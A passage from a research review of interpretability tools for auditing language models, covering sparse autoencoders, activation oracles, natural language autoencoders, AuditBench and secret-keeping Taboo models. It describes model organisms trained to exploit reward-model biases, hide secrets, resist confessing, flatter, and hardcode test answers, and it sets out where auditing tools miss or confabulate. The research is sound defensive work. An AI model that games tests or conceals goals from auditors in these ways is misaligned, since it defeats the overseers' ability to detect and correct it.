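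One researcher on the best-performing team used an SAE to find those documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until they found one for reward-model biases. Anthropic then used the same sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks training documents by similarity of meaning without using the target model's activations. The search found the documents just as well, probably because the sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways. The SAE result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that the team had read the model's hidden knowledge.

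The SAE had an advantage when the query didn't resemble the documents. Searching the training data for a chocolate omelette recipe finds only other recipes. But while the model wrote such a recipe, some of the active features concerned reward-model biases, and switching them on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This intervention is better evidence for the SAE than the team's win, because it connects the planted knowledge to a particular behavior.

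### Reruns with automated auditors

Human teams can't play the same game twice, and four teams are too few to compare tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how researchers reran the audit in 2025 with agents that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. These rates may not carry over to other models, because the researchers also used this game to develop the agents.

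Agents in that rerun could win with an SAE trained on the target model's own data, but not with one trained without the synthetic documents. The SAE may therefore have been little more than another way to search for those documents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage by training both an SAE and an NLA, which describes activations in prose, on generic text only. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it lacked knowledge of the original audit.

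Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with the NLA found the root cause in 12–15% of runs. Agents without the NLA found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the response, and found one that called the behavior a case of known reward-model biases. Adding SAEs did not reliably help, whichever other tools the agents had. The SAEs showed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias.

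The NLA also raised the win rate of agents that could search all the training data, but not of agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the synthetic documents. The pretraining-only agents typically searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. They did better than agents with all the data, which mostly searched the later stages of training, apparently because they expected misalignment to start there. A fault that arises naturally may not come from such documents, so the result for agents without training data is more relevant to real audits.

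The win rates also depend on what counted as a win. The grader, Claude Opus 4.6, credited a report if it established that the model knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, for example by naming the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought the 2025 rubric gave too little credit to reports that established this from the model's internals, so they added a clause to count such evidence. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them, and kept it fixed for all runs. The clause did not favour the NLA over the SAE, since an SAE feature for reward-model bias would have earned the same credit. However, an agent can win by repeating one NLA description, so the win rate doesn't show how many of the others were true.

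The choice of layer also mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA just before the model's midpoint, where Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model often included specific biases but not reward models. Lindsey and colleagues had found no reward-model feature in later layers either, so the information may be harder to read there. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would have no earlier result to guide them, and if they chose the wrong layer, they would see problem behaviors but not their cause.

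It is also unclear how much the NLA read from the activations. It began as a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained what the synthetic documents had taught. If it detected a chocolate recipe in the activations, it could have filled in the rest from what it already knew. An auditor would still learn something true about the target model, but the result would be weaker evidence that the NLA can read activations.

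### Secret words and secret instructions

Models with a secret word allow a cleaner test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* tests NLAs on models that give hints about a word but never say it.<br>

The NLAs in that paper (2026) come from the original models, before anyone planted a secret word, so their weights can't contain the secret. Where three models with different secret words had received identical text, the NLA's output included the model's own word at 12–25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. The information about which word belonged to which model must therefore have come from the activations, since neither the text nor the NLA's weights contained it.

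The design of these models comes from Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues' *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), which describes three kinds of secret:

- a "Taboo" model gives hints about a word such as "gold", which appears in neither its training data nor its prompts;
- another model follows instructions written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of characters, but refuses to reveal them;
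- a third gives advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knows the user's gender.

The researchers first checked that each model had learned its secret. For example, they asked a Taboo model for hints about a word of its choice, expecting hints about its secret word. They then gave a small language model a tool's output and one exchange with the target model, and had it guess the secret.

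On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and SAEs improved the guesses in most settings. As a null control, Cywiński and colleagues applied the same tools to the original models, which had no planted secret. The output did not help or made the guesses worse, except that the original model could already decode some Base64. The useful signal therefore came mostly from the training that planted the secrets.

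When the prompts asked for the secret directly, methods that don't use activations did best. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. A related method has the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy may not apply. Both revealed the encoded instructions and the user's gender over 90% of the time. Tools that read activations helped less, and no method worked well on Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without recalling its secret, so its activations may not contain the secret.

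### AuditBench

AuditBench allows comparisons across many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, such as constant flattery and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behavior in two ways, with demonstrations and with documents, and combined each method with both weaker and stronger training against confession, which produced 56 models. The stronger training rewards answers that reveal nothing and also penalises confessions.

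An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeded if any of them was right. The most successful tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts, ran them on the target model, and returned the responses to the agent.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
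| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three methods without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or change activations helped with some models and not others. With the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate on document-trained models from 40.2% to 46.9% but changed it by less than a point on demonstration-trained models. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 on demonstration-trained ones. Activation oracles and a form of steering derived from prefilling did best among these tools, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little.

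Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without an agent. In one test, a language model saw only a tool's output and made ten guesses. In another, a judge who knew the answer decided whether each output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the reason is that agents neglected useful tools. They never used raw-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper model. Other tools produced false leads. For example, models steered towards honesty admitted to misbehavior they did not show. Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One target model cheated on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but agents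 kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

A more capable agent might close some of this gap, so a low score doesn't prove that a tool reads activations badly. A high score can also mislead, because an agent gets full marks for one right guess in ten, even if the other nine describe behaviors the model doesn't have. In a real audit, someone would have to investigate all ten.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

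Planted properties may be easier to find than natural ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that narrow fine-tuning changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. They compared 33 planted-property models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, with the versions from before fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 10,000 samples of general text and computed, for each of the first five token positions j,

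δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before fine-tuning),

where hⱼ is the activation in the middle layer. They then looked for words related to δⱼ and used it to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model that had learned to love cats from nothing but lists of numbers, the related words included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". When they steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it brought up cats.

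An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to identify what the fine-tuning was about. A grader scored its answer from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad topic. Other agents saw the models' ordinary answers instead of the activation differences.

| Information for the agent | Prompts it could send to the models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
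| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training text is about baking cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cake baking all the time. To test this, they patched activations from the original model into each fine-tuned model, only along δ. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning texts much more than patching along differences between random activations did. Two of the three models also became better at predicting general text, which supports the overfitting explanation. In the third, patching seemed disruptive along any direction.

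Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind, so a tool can succeed on narrowly trained models by detecting a trace that natural properties may not leave. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that Minder and colleagues' simple method, which needs no decoder, did better on average than activation oracles and NLAs on models trained to give bad advice.

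The main remedy is to mix unrelated texts into the fine-tuning data. Adding one unrelated text for every ten about the planted facts weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2. But in a small Llama model, the smallest share of unrelated text that removed the traces also weakened the model's belief in the planted facts. Using fewer fine-tuning texts had a similar drawback, and blocking the relevant concepts during training had limited effect. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible without losing the planted property, and they warn that other artefacts may remain.

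Cywiński and colleagues had this problem in an earlier draft, for which they trained the Taboo and gender models without unrelated conversations. This made tools that read activations unrealistically effective on Taboo, so they retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated data as data about the secret. The same effect may have helped in earlier demonstrations. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), for example, describes a Taboo model in which an SAE feature for the secret word "smile" was strongly active on many tokens, although the model never said the word.

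AuditBench fits this pattern. Its document-trained models, which learned from 40,000 texts about a single behavior, were easier to audit than those that also learned from ordinary conversations. The training methods differ in other ways too, so narrow training data may not be the only reason. The reward-bias model may be less affected because documents about the biases were a very small part of its training data.

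Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested more realistic ways to plant a behavior. They made 61 small models with seven training methods. One method mixed the planted data into a model's normal later training instead of adding it afterwards, which often made the behavior harder for interpretability tools to find. Large differences between models remained even after the researchers accounted for how strongly each model showed its behavior. A tool's success rate on one set of planted models may therefore depend as much on the training method as on the tool.

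### What the builder does not know

Even with more realistic training, a second limitation would remain, because the builder of a planted-property model knows only what went into the training data and how the model behaves afterwards, not where the model stores each variable, which the builder of a compiled network does know.

Sometimes a model does not behave as its builder intended. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of the 13 AuditBench models checked met criteria that the researchers had fixed in advance. A model had to show its intended behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its lead over an ordinary Qwen3-14B had to exceed 20 percentage points.

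Training can also plant behaviors by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts and found that some models finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. They traced this to a bug in the data for the stronger training against confession, where an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. Before the correction, an auditor who reported only this behavior would have lost the game despite describing the model correctly.

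*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model with a planted behavior should also remain about as capable as the original. It reviews whether earlier researchers checked how natural their models' activations were. For the reward-bias model, it lists only a measurement of the planted behavior.

Checks like these still don't reveal how a model represents what it has learned. A model that gives advice suited to women might represent the user as a woman, or it might have learned separate habits for questions about health, clothes and sport. The reward-bias model offers stronger evidence of a single goal, because it exploited biases it had not practised and because features for reward-model bias influenced its recipes. But even this model may do some things out of habit, such as asking a user for a tip without representing reward models at all. If so, an NLA that mentioned reward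 models when describing that activation would help an auditor win the game, but the description would be a confabulation.

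## Where a decoder's answer comes from

A decoder can output a planted secret without extracting it from the target model's activations. The decoder is also a language model, so it may have inferred the answer from the prompt or learned it in its own training. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what inputs the decoder receives and what answers it could produce without the activations.

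### Putting an activation into a second model

The simplest decoders need no training. In Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and others, 2024) and SelfIE (Chen and others, 2024), researchers run the target model on a text and store the activation at one token. They then prompt a second model for, say, the name of a city, and include a placeholder in the prompt. While the second model processes the prompt, they replace its activation at the placeholder with the stored one, and then let the model continue writing. The second model is usually a copy of the target, so that activations mean roughly the same thing in both.

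The second model never encountered this situation in training. LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) addresses that problem by training the decoder for the task, as Barez and colleagues explain. A commercial language model writes prompts that give the target model a persona or a goal, such as talking like a pirate, and also writes questions and answers about those prompts. Researchers collect the target's activations on the prompts and train the decoder to produce the written answers from them.

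Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a much wider range of questions. An oracle's prompt states which layer the activations come from, contains one placeholder for each activation, and ends with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Near the start of the oracle's computation, the researchers add a rescaled copy of the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

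h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 20), the formula adds (0, 5), and h′ is (3, 9). Only the direction of v gets through, not its length. Karvonen and colleagues add v because replacing h outright, as LatentQA does, made activations at that layer grow about 100,000-fold during training.

They trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds:

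- 600,000 examples ask for the words just before or after the passage that the activations came from, half of them from web pages and half from chats;
- 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true;
- 64,000 are LatentQA's questions about the target's instructions.

Each oracle starts as a copy of its target model. The training examples all come from ordinary models, but the researchers then use the oracle on fine-tuned versions of the target.

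### What the oracles scored

Karvonen and colleagues tried the oracles on four auditing tasks. Three used Cywiński and colleagues' secret-keeping models. On the Taboo models, which give hints about a word but never say it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations. On the models with encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best such tool scored 52%. For each of these tasks, they wrote two questions and used the one that did better on separate validation prompts.

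In the fourth task, an agent had to identify what kind of bad advice a model had learned to give. Its average grade with the oracle's help was about 2 out of 5, the same as with Minder and colleagues' activation differences. Few of the models misbehaved outside their own subject, so 2 was close to the highest grade available. The oracles matched or beat the earlier activation-reading tools on all four tasks and were the best method of any kind on three.

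Broader training helped, and the full mixture gave the best result in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. A mixture that included predicting nearby words did better on most tests than an equally large one without it, so variety mattered as well as quantity.

### Three sources of a right answer

Suppose the target model reads a text about the United States, and researchers ask a decoder which currency the country uses. The answer "dollar" could have come from any of three places:

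- the target model had recalled the dollar, and the activation carried that fact;
- the text mentioned dollars, and the decoder recovered the words of the text from the activation;
- the decoder recovered only "United States" and supplied the currency from its own training.

Privileged information is information available from a model's internals but not from its input text or by prompting. Only a fact that the target model worked out or recalled can qualify. Recovering the input text from the activations is called "text inversion". It is a serious worry for activation oracles, since most of their training examples reward them for predicting nearby words. Aware of this risk, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle a single activation in two-thirds of their yes-or-no examples, because many of the questions can be answered from the text once the oracle has the whole sequence.

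As in the audit of the reward-bias model, a decoder that starts as a copy of the target already contains most of the same information, so its guesses will usually be right.

### Answering without the activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) begins with a test that earlier papers had used as evidence that decoders work. The target reads a prompt that mentions a subject, and the decoder has to give a fact about that subject from the activations. The facts fall into six categories: countries' currencies, dishes' countries of origin, athletes' sports, athletes' positions, the companies behind products, and the constellations that stars belong to. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text and the question, with no activations.

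| Method | What it receives | Accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy on Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | Activations of every token | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model | The text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes came last even though it had one attempt for every layer of the decoder and scored a point if any of them worked. The LatentQA decoder beat the ordinary Llama model on athletes' sports (0.84 to 0.76) but lost on dishes (0.45 to 0.58). Some of its wins may reflect practice at giving short answers, because an answer counted only if the right word appeared within 20 tokens, and a wordy model can use those up before it reaches the answer.

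Equal scores mean the test cannot show whether the decoder used or ignored what the target had computed, so a high score is no evidence of privileged information.

Li and colleagues then checked whether a decoder could recover the text from the activations. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from Llama's activations at layer 15. They passed the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama model, which answered the questions without access to the activations. Its accuracy across the six categories averaged 0.64, the same as the LatentQA decoder's. A Llama model they had tuned on LatentQA's questions in text form averaged 0.54.

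Rebuilding a text from a single activation worked less well, and the ordinary model's accuracy fell to between 0.25 and 0.31. Patchscopes scored 0.38, but it averaged about 0.10 when Li and colleagues allowed it only one attempt from layer 15. They think the rebuilt text is unlikely to contain anything the target had computed, because the training rewarded only exact reconstruction.

### People who do not exist

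A stricter test needs facts that the target model has learned and the decoder hasn't. Li and colleagues invented a set of people and gave each a country, a music genre, a board game, and a favourite food, drink and sport. They fine-tuned the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them, but didn't train the decoder on any of this material. Their dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the original, the attributes suit the person's name, so a reader could guess some of them. The shuffled version assigns the same attributes at random. In the fantasy version, both the people and their attributes are made up.

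On the original version, the LatentQA decoder named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for an ordinary model that saw only the text. On the shuffled version, the decoder's score for countries fell to 3%, and it got no more than 8% on any attribute. When the decoder received activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers agreed better with the original attributes than with the shuffled ones. Its answers reflected what a person with that name would probably like.

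The LatentQA decoder and Patchscopes both scored zero on every attribute in the fantasy version, although the target model had learned the answers. The decoder might have failed to produce these answers even if it had picked up some of their meaning, because they were made-up words it had never seen. The shuffled version is the fairer test because its answers are ordinary words.

The most damaging result comes from a pair of experiments with a larger fantasy dataset. Li and colleagues first trained the decoder on the same invented facts as the target. Its accuracy rose from zero to between 15% and 33%, depending on the attribute, which suggested that it had learned to read the target. A linear probe on the target's activations did about as well, at 18% to 38%. They then replaced the target with an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on facts about these invented people. A faithful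 decoder would now score zero, because the new target had no information about them. The LatentQA decoder scored between 12% and 45%. It averaged 27%, compared with 24% when the target had been trained on the facts.

The decoder failed this null control. It got only a name from the activation and supplied the rest itself. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses account for part of the 27%, but those answers didn't come from the target either.

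Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the PersonaQA test, rebuilt because the original data was not public. They used the shuffled version, so an oracle could gain little by guessing from a name. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained copy of the model to about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. The oracles had never seen the invented facts, so they were probably reading something the target had learned. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the scores were low because the fine-tuned targets knew the facts only superficially. These models answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people but were close to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

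Even a perfect score on PersonaQA would not show that a decoder conveys privileged information in the strict sense, because anyone could get the same facts by asking the target model.

### Facts that neither the text nor the target gives away

Taboo models come closer to a strict test because they are trained to withhold the secret word. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, tested four oracles on such models, using 20 secret words, 100 prompts and three wordings of the question. Without activations, an oracle would receive the same input whatever the secret word was, so it could be right at most 5% of the time. With activations, the oracles' written answers were right in 22–43% of trials, which neither the text nor the oracle's own knowledge can explain. However, accuracy was ten times as high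 for the easiest words as for the hardest, and planted secrets may be easier to read than natural ones.

An oracle that recovers the text could still use a Taboo model's hints to guess the secret word. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) includes a control for this. The user asks for a hint, and the researchers force every model to give the same neutral reply. Since the text is identical for every secret word, any difference between the oracle's answers has to come from the activations.

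*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) provides further evidence, this time from a model without a planted secret. It reports a test with 489 multiple-choice questions about replies that Qwen3.6-27B had not yet written, such as whether it would open a joke with a greeting or go straight to the set-up. The answer key came from sampling the model's actual replies.

| Method | Accuracy |
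|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 71% |
| Copy of Qwen trained to answer questions about Qwen's behavior | 63% |
| Qwen, asked about its own coming reply | 58% |
| Qwen, reading the prompt as an outside monitor | 50% |
| GLM-5.3, a much larger model, reading the prompt | 48% |

The most important comparison is with the trained copy of Qwen, because the monitors without special training may have lost for lack of practice. The oracle beat the trained copy by eight points, which suggests that the activations provided information that even a well-trained model missed when it had only the prompt. But the questions come from a dataset that Choi and others (2026) made for their work on activation oracles, so the oracle may have had more practice at this exact task.

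### Vague answers and leading questions

Oracles that do well on such tests can still be frustrating to use. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the released Qwen3 oracles on problems unlike their training examples. The answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when the researchers pressed for specifics, the oracles gave confident but fabricated details.

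An earlier post on the same work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes a test in which the nearby text did not reveal the answer. The target model worked on problems that were either complete or lacked a necessary measurement. The researchers collected 54 phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that the model wrote in both situations. The oracle had to determine whether information was missing from the activations on such a phrase alone. It gave the same answer in both situations for 53 of the 54 phrases. The oracle may not be entirely responsible for this result, because the target model may not have detected the missing measurement either, in which case its activations would not have contained the answer.

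The same researchers used the oracle to look for sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to suit the user. The oracle barely separated sycophantic answers from others, with an AUROC of 0.60. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that results like this are largely due to the scoring. Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, which brings accuracy down to chance. On their own sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, but an AUROC of 0.83 when they compared its raw scores for "Yes" and "No" instead of taking its answer. Scoring cannot fully explain the earlier failure, since 0.60 was already an AUROC, but that figure came from only 20 prompts.

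The wording of a question can decide whether an oracle finds anything. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a model had to recommend either walking or driving. Researchers took activations from 16 cases in which it had already written that the user should walk, and changed nothing but the question to the oracle:

| Question | Right answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 |
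| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 |

If an oracle misses an answer that is already in the text, its failure to find a hidden plan is weak evidence that the model has none. The paper therefore recommends testing each wording with a positive control, a case with a known answer that the oracle should find. Its own best wording only just passes, since tossing a coin to choose between "walk" and "drive" would give 11 or more right answers out of 16 about one time in ten. And because "walk" was correct in all 16 cases, an oracle that always chose the first option would have scored 16. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) addresses this order bias by asking whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", asking again with the options reversed, and averaging the results.

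An oracle can also make up an answer based on the wording of the question. Torrielli and colleagues asked oracles questions such as "What is the secret word in this text?" Almost none of the wrong answers named any of the 20 possible words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing at all, often taking the word from the question. Yet the activations frequently held the right answer. When the researchers had the oracles score all 20 candidates instead, the secret word scored highest in a third to a half of these same failed cases.

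The oracle's accuracy also depends on which layer the activations come from. On Qwen3.6-27B, it was 41% with activations from three-quarters of the way through the target model and only 6% with activations from the middle, although the oracle's training had covered both.

### When to trust an answer

An auditor who can't verify an answer would at least like to know how likely it is to be right. A confidence score is well calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts n answers into ten bands of confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

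ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|,

where nₖ is the number of answers in band k. Suppose an oracle gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which half are right, and 40 answers with 30% confidence, of which 12 are right. The gaps are 0.4 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The researchers also computed an AUROC, here the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one.

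The table gives the range of results over the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| The probability the oracle gives to the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| The probability of the answer's own tokens | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| The agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
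| The oracle scores each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence number that an oracle writes is useless for judging whether its answer is right. One oracle wrote "100" nearly every time, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong. The oracles do have some information about their own reliability, which shows in the probabilities they assign to fixed labels such as "low" and "very high". Torrielli and colleagues think that chat training makes models tend to state high confidence, which keeps this information from showing in the numbers they write.

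Scoring a list of candidates works best, but someone has to supply the list, and the method always ranks some candidate first, even if the model has no secret. An auditor looking for an unknown goal has neither a list nor solved examples, and has to use repeated sampling or token probabilities instead. Torrielli and colleagues say the ranking of answers then matters more than exact percentages, because the auditor can check the most confident answers first.

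On the Taboo task, the oracle built by Bauer and colleagues answered correctly 46.6% of the time. When they drew ten samples for each question and kept an answer only if at least 80% of them agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. Checking for agreement guards against random invention better than against consistent bias. If a decoder always fills in the same stereotype, as LatentQA's seems to have done with the shuffled people, its samples will agree even though they are wrong.

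### Better questions for training

Bauer and colleagues also tried to improve the oracles, and attributed much of the vagueness to LatentQA's questions. Those questions ask about details of a prompt that may be hard to recover from the activations, so training on them may teach an oracle to guess. To replace them, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations on it. Training on these questions rewards an oracle for using the activations to tell where the target's reasoning is heading.

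The original recipe scored 0.244 on AObench, a set of tests that covers vagueness, hallucination, sycophancy, secret words and other tasks, with scores adjusted for chance. Swapping in the new questions alone raised this to 0.310, the largest single gain. Three more changes brought the score to 0.435: feeding the oracle five neighbouring layers at once, having it predict nearby words in the target's own writing instead of web pages, and doubling the strength of the inserted activation. The stronger insertion raised the hallucination score from 79% to 85% (higher is better).

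The amount of input also affects how an oracle compares with a text-only reader. When asked why a model was about to change course in its reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score was higher than the target model's score with the full text. Earlier comparisons that gave the oracle a single activation may therefore have understated its performance.

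Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in capability as marginal and say that the new oracles still hallucinate often. The oracles they trained on narrow tasks never did better than simple linear probes. The researchers add that in many settings, one can learn the same thing by reading the target's written reasoning.

### Recovering the text first

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to text inversion by using it as the method. Zhao, He and colleagues point out that when a decoder answers a question directly and gets it wrong, nobody can tell whether it failed to read the activation or failed to answer the question. They split the work between two models. One rebuilds the source text from the activation of the text's last token, without seeing any question. The other answers questions using only the rebuilt text, which a person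 can also read.

The rebuilding model first learns to reproduce texts word for word, then goes through preference training. It writes eight versions of each text, and a scoring rule picks a better one and a worse one. Training then makes the better version more likely relative to the worse. The score is

R = 0.35·G + 0.35·D + 0.30·A.

G measures whether the rebuilt text supports a correct answer about the gist, and D measures whether it supports one about a detail. A is an F1 score for how well the names and numbers in the rebuilt text match those in the source.

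Zhao and colleagues trained an adapter to translate between Llama 3.1 8B and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. On Llama's activations, the Qwen3 model averaged 0.39 on gist and detail questions before preference training and 0.62 after it, compared with 0.48 for LatentQA and 0.42 for activation oracles. The Qwen3 result is notable for a small model from another family, since Li and colleagues had found that a LatentQA decoder built on Ministral got at most 20% right in any category from Llama's activations.

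The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because the same Qwen model that scored the final answers had also supplied the scores for preference training. In a separate test with a different judge, the method scored 0.77 at identifying the intent of harmful requests, while the best earlier decoder scored 0.66. Preference training also caused repetition. In 37% of the small model's rebuilt texts, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats.

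For hallucination, the most telling test used 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes. This time a Llama model did the rebuilding.

| Method | Right name | Invented name | Age within two years | Right sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 33% | 99% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 39% | 100% |
| Two-stage method before preference training | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% |
| Two-stage method after preference training | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% |
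| Answering model with no text at all | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

The two-stage method is more reliable because it leaves out what it cannot recover. It rarely produces a made-up name, but it almost never produces the right one. Preference training also made it less accurate at recovering ages, and it identified the patient's sex no better than an answering model given no text.

This design almost inevitably gives up privileged information, because its training target is the source text and anything the target model inferred beyond that text counts as a mistake. Suppose a Taboo model's secret word is "gold" and the user asks for a hint. "Gold" would be a correct answer from an activation oracle, but training discourages a rebuilding model from writing it because the word was not in the text. The method is useful for finding out what text a model was given, for example when the original is not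 available, but an auditor usually has the text already.

The two-stage method could still give auditors a useful baseline, because it deliberately rebuilds the input text and answers from it, which Li and colleagues suspected other decoders of doing unnoticed. If an oracle can answer questions that can't be answered from the rebuilt text, its answers may contain information beyond the input. But a poor reconstruction would make any oracle appear to do this, so the safest comparison is still with a model that has the full original text.

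## Rebuilding the activation as a test of the explanation

Zhao and colleagues' decoder rebuilds a text from an activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in text, then rebuilds the activation from that description. Researchers always have the original activation for comparison, so they can score any description without knowing what the activation means. Anthropic counts an explanation as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction. A description can meet that standard and still be false, and experiments since the method appeared in May 2026 suggest that this happens often.

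### Training an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with two copies of the target model. The first becomes the verbalizer. They use a fixed prompt to have it describe a vector, and they replace the embedding of a placeholder token in that prompt with the activation, scaled by a constant. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The second copy, cut off after the layer that the activation came from, becomes the reconstructor. It receives the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. The researchers scale all activations to length 1, so only their directions matter.

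A plain copy of the target model writes nonsense when used as a verbalizer, because it has never encountered a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore give both the verbalizer and the reconstructor a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 write a short analysis of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce the analysis from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the analysis. The researchers ask Claude to name the four or five features a language model would most need to predict the next words, and to focus on what that model must be "thinking about". Claude sees only the text, so its analyses are guesses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these analyses introduce unknown biases.

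The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the version released for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation h. The reconstructor turns each description into a guess ĥ, and the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² is the error. If four descriptions have errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.4, so training makes the first two more likely and the other two less likely. The same step also updates the reconstructor's weights to bring its guesses closer to h. Training does not include any check of whether the descriptions are true.

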